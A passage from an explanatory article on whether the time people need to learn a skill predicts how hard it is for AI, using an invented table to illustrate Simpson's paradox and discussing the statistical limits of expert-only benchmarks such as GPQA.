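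These proofs refute the strong claim that AI can't do what takes people the longest to learn. But they don't show how often AI succeeds at such problems, because companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely list the ones they tried without success. Quanta Magazine reported that P versus NP, perhaps the best-known open problem in computer science, was still unsolved in early December 2026.

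One would also expect such successes to come first in mathematics, because it has published proofs and checkable answers. The same models would have neither advantage in running a restaurant kitchen, which many people learn to do in a few years.

### How combining fields can reverse the result

Mathematics and kitchens differ in training time, but also in how much people have written down. A chart that contains both may therefore show the effect of written records when it seems to show the effect of training. Suppose researchers test an AI system on four skills, two from a field with good records and two from a field with poor ones. All the numbers are invented:

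| Field | Human training time | AI success |
|---|---|---|
| Well recorded | 2 years | 90% |
| Well recorded | 8 years | 80% |
| Poorly recorded | 6 months | 40% |
| Poorly recorded | 3 years | 30% |

In both fields, AI does worse on the skill that takes people longer to learn. But in a single straight-line fit to all four skills, AI's success rate rises by 3.8 percentage points per year of training, which makes skills that take longer to learn look easier. If each field has its own starting level but the same slope, the success rate falls by 2.0 points per year. The rank correlation between training time and success is −1 within each field and zero across all four skills.

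This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because the well-recorded field has both longer training times and higher success rates. If the poorly recorded field had the longer training times, combining the fields would exaggerate the decline instead.

Within cybersecurity, models took longer to master tasks that need more experience, and within school mathematics, they did worse on the later grades. Across occupations, however, exposure to AI mostly rises with preparation. Jobs that require a degree tend to have textbooks, journals and a lot of written work, while jobs people learn in a week often consist of physical tasks nobody has described in detail.

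Comparing skills with equally good written records and equally checkable answers is the right way to learn whether training time improves predictions of how hard a task is for AI. It is less clearly the right way to learn whether training time has any effect at all. People write textbooks partly because a skill takes long to learn, so adjusting for written records would remove one of the ways in which long human training makes a skill easier for AI.

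#### Why expert-only tests show so little

Tests like GDPval and GPQA avoid some of this confusion by including only tasks from one end of the scale, but that makes them nearly useless for measuring a trend. If AI success rates fell by one percentage point for every year of training, tasks that need 14 and 16 years would differ by only two points. To rule out chance, researchers usually want the expected difference to be at least twice its standard error. At a success rate of about 66%, that would take roughly 4,500 independent tasks in each group, while GPQA has 448 questions in total.

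Anthropic's index has more than enough conversations to detect a two-point difference, but errors in Claude's ratings, or differences in which users ask which questions, could easily produce a difference that small. A larger sample wouldn't correct either problem.

Researchers can compare skills only while a model solves some tasks and fails others. When every model solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, models could hardly do worse on problems with a high background rating than on the rest. Scores also can't differ much once models get nearly everything right. In cybersecurity, the period between these extremes lasted only a couple of years for the apprentice and expert levels.
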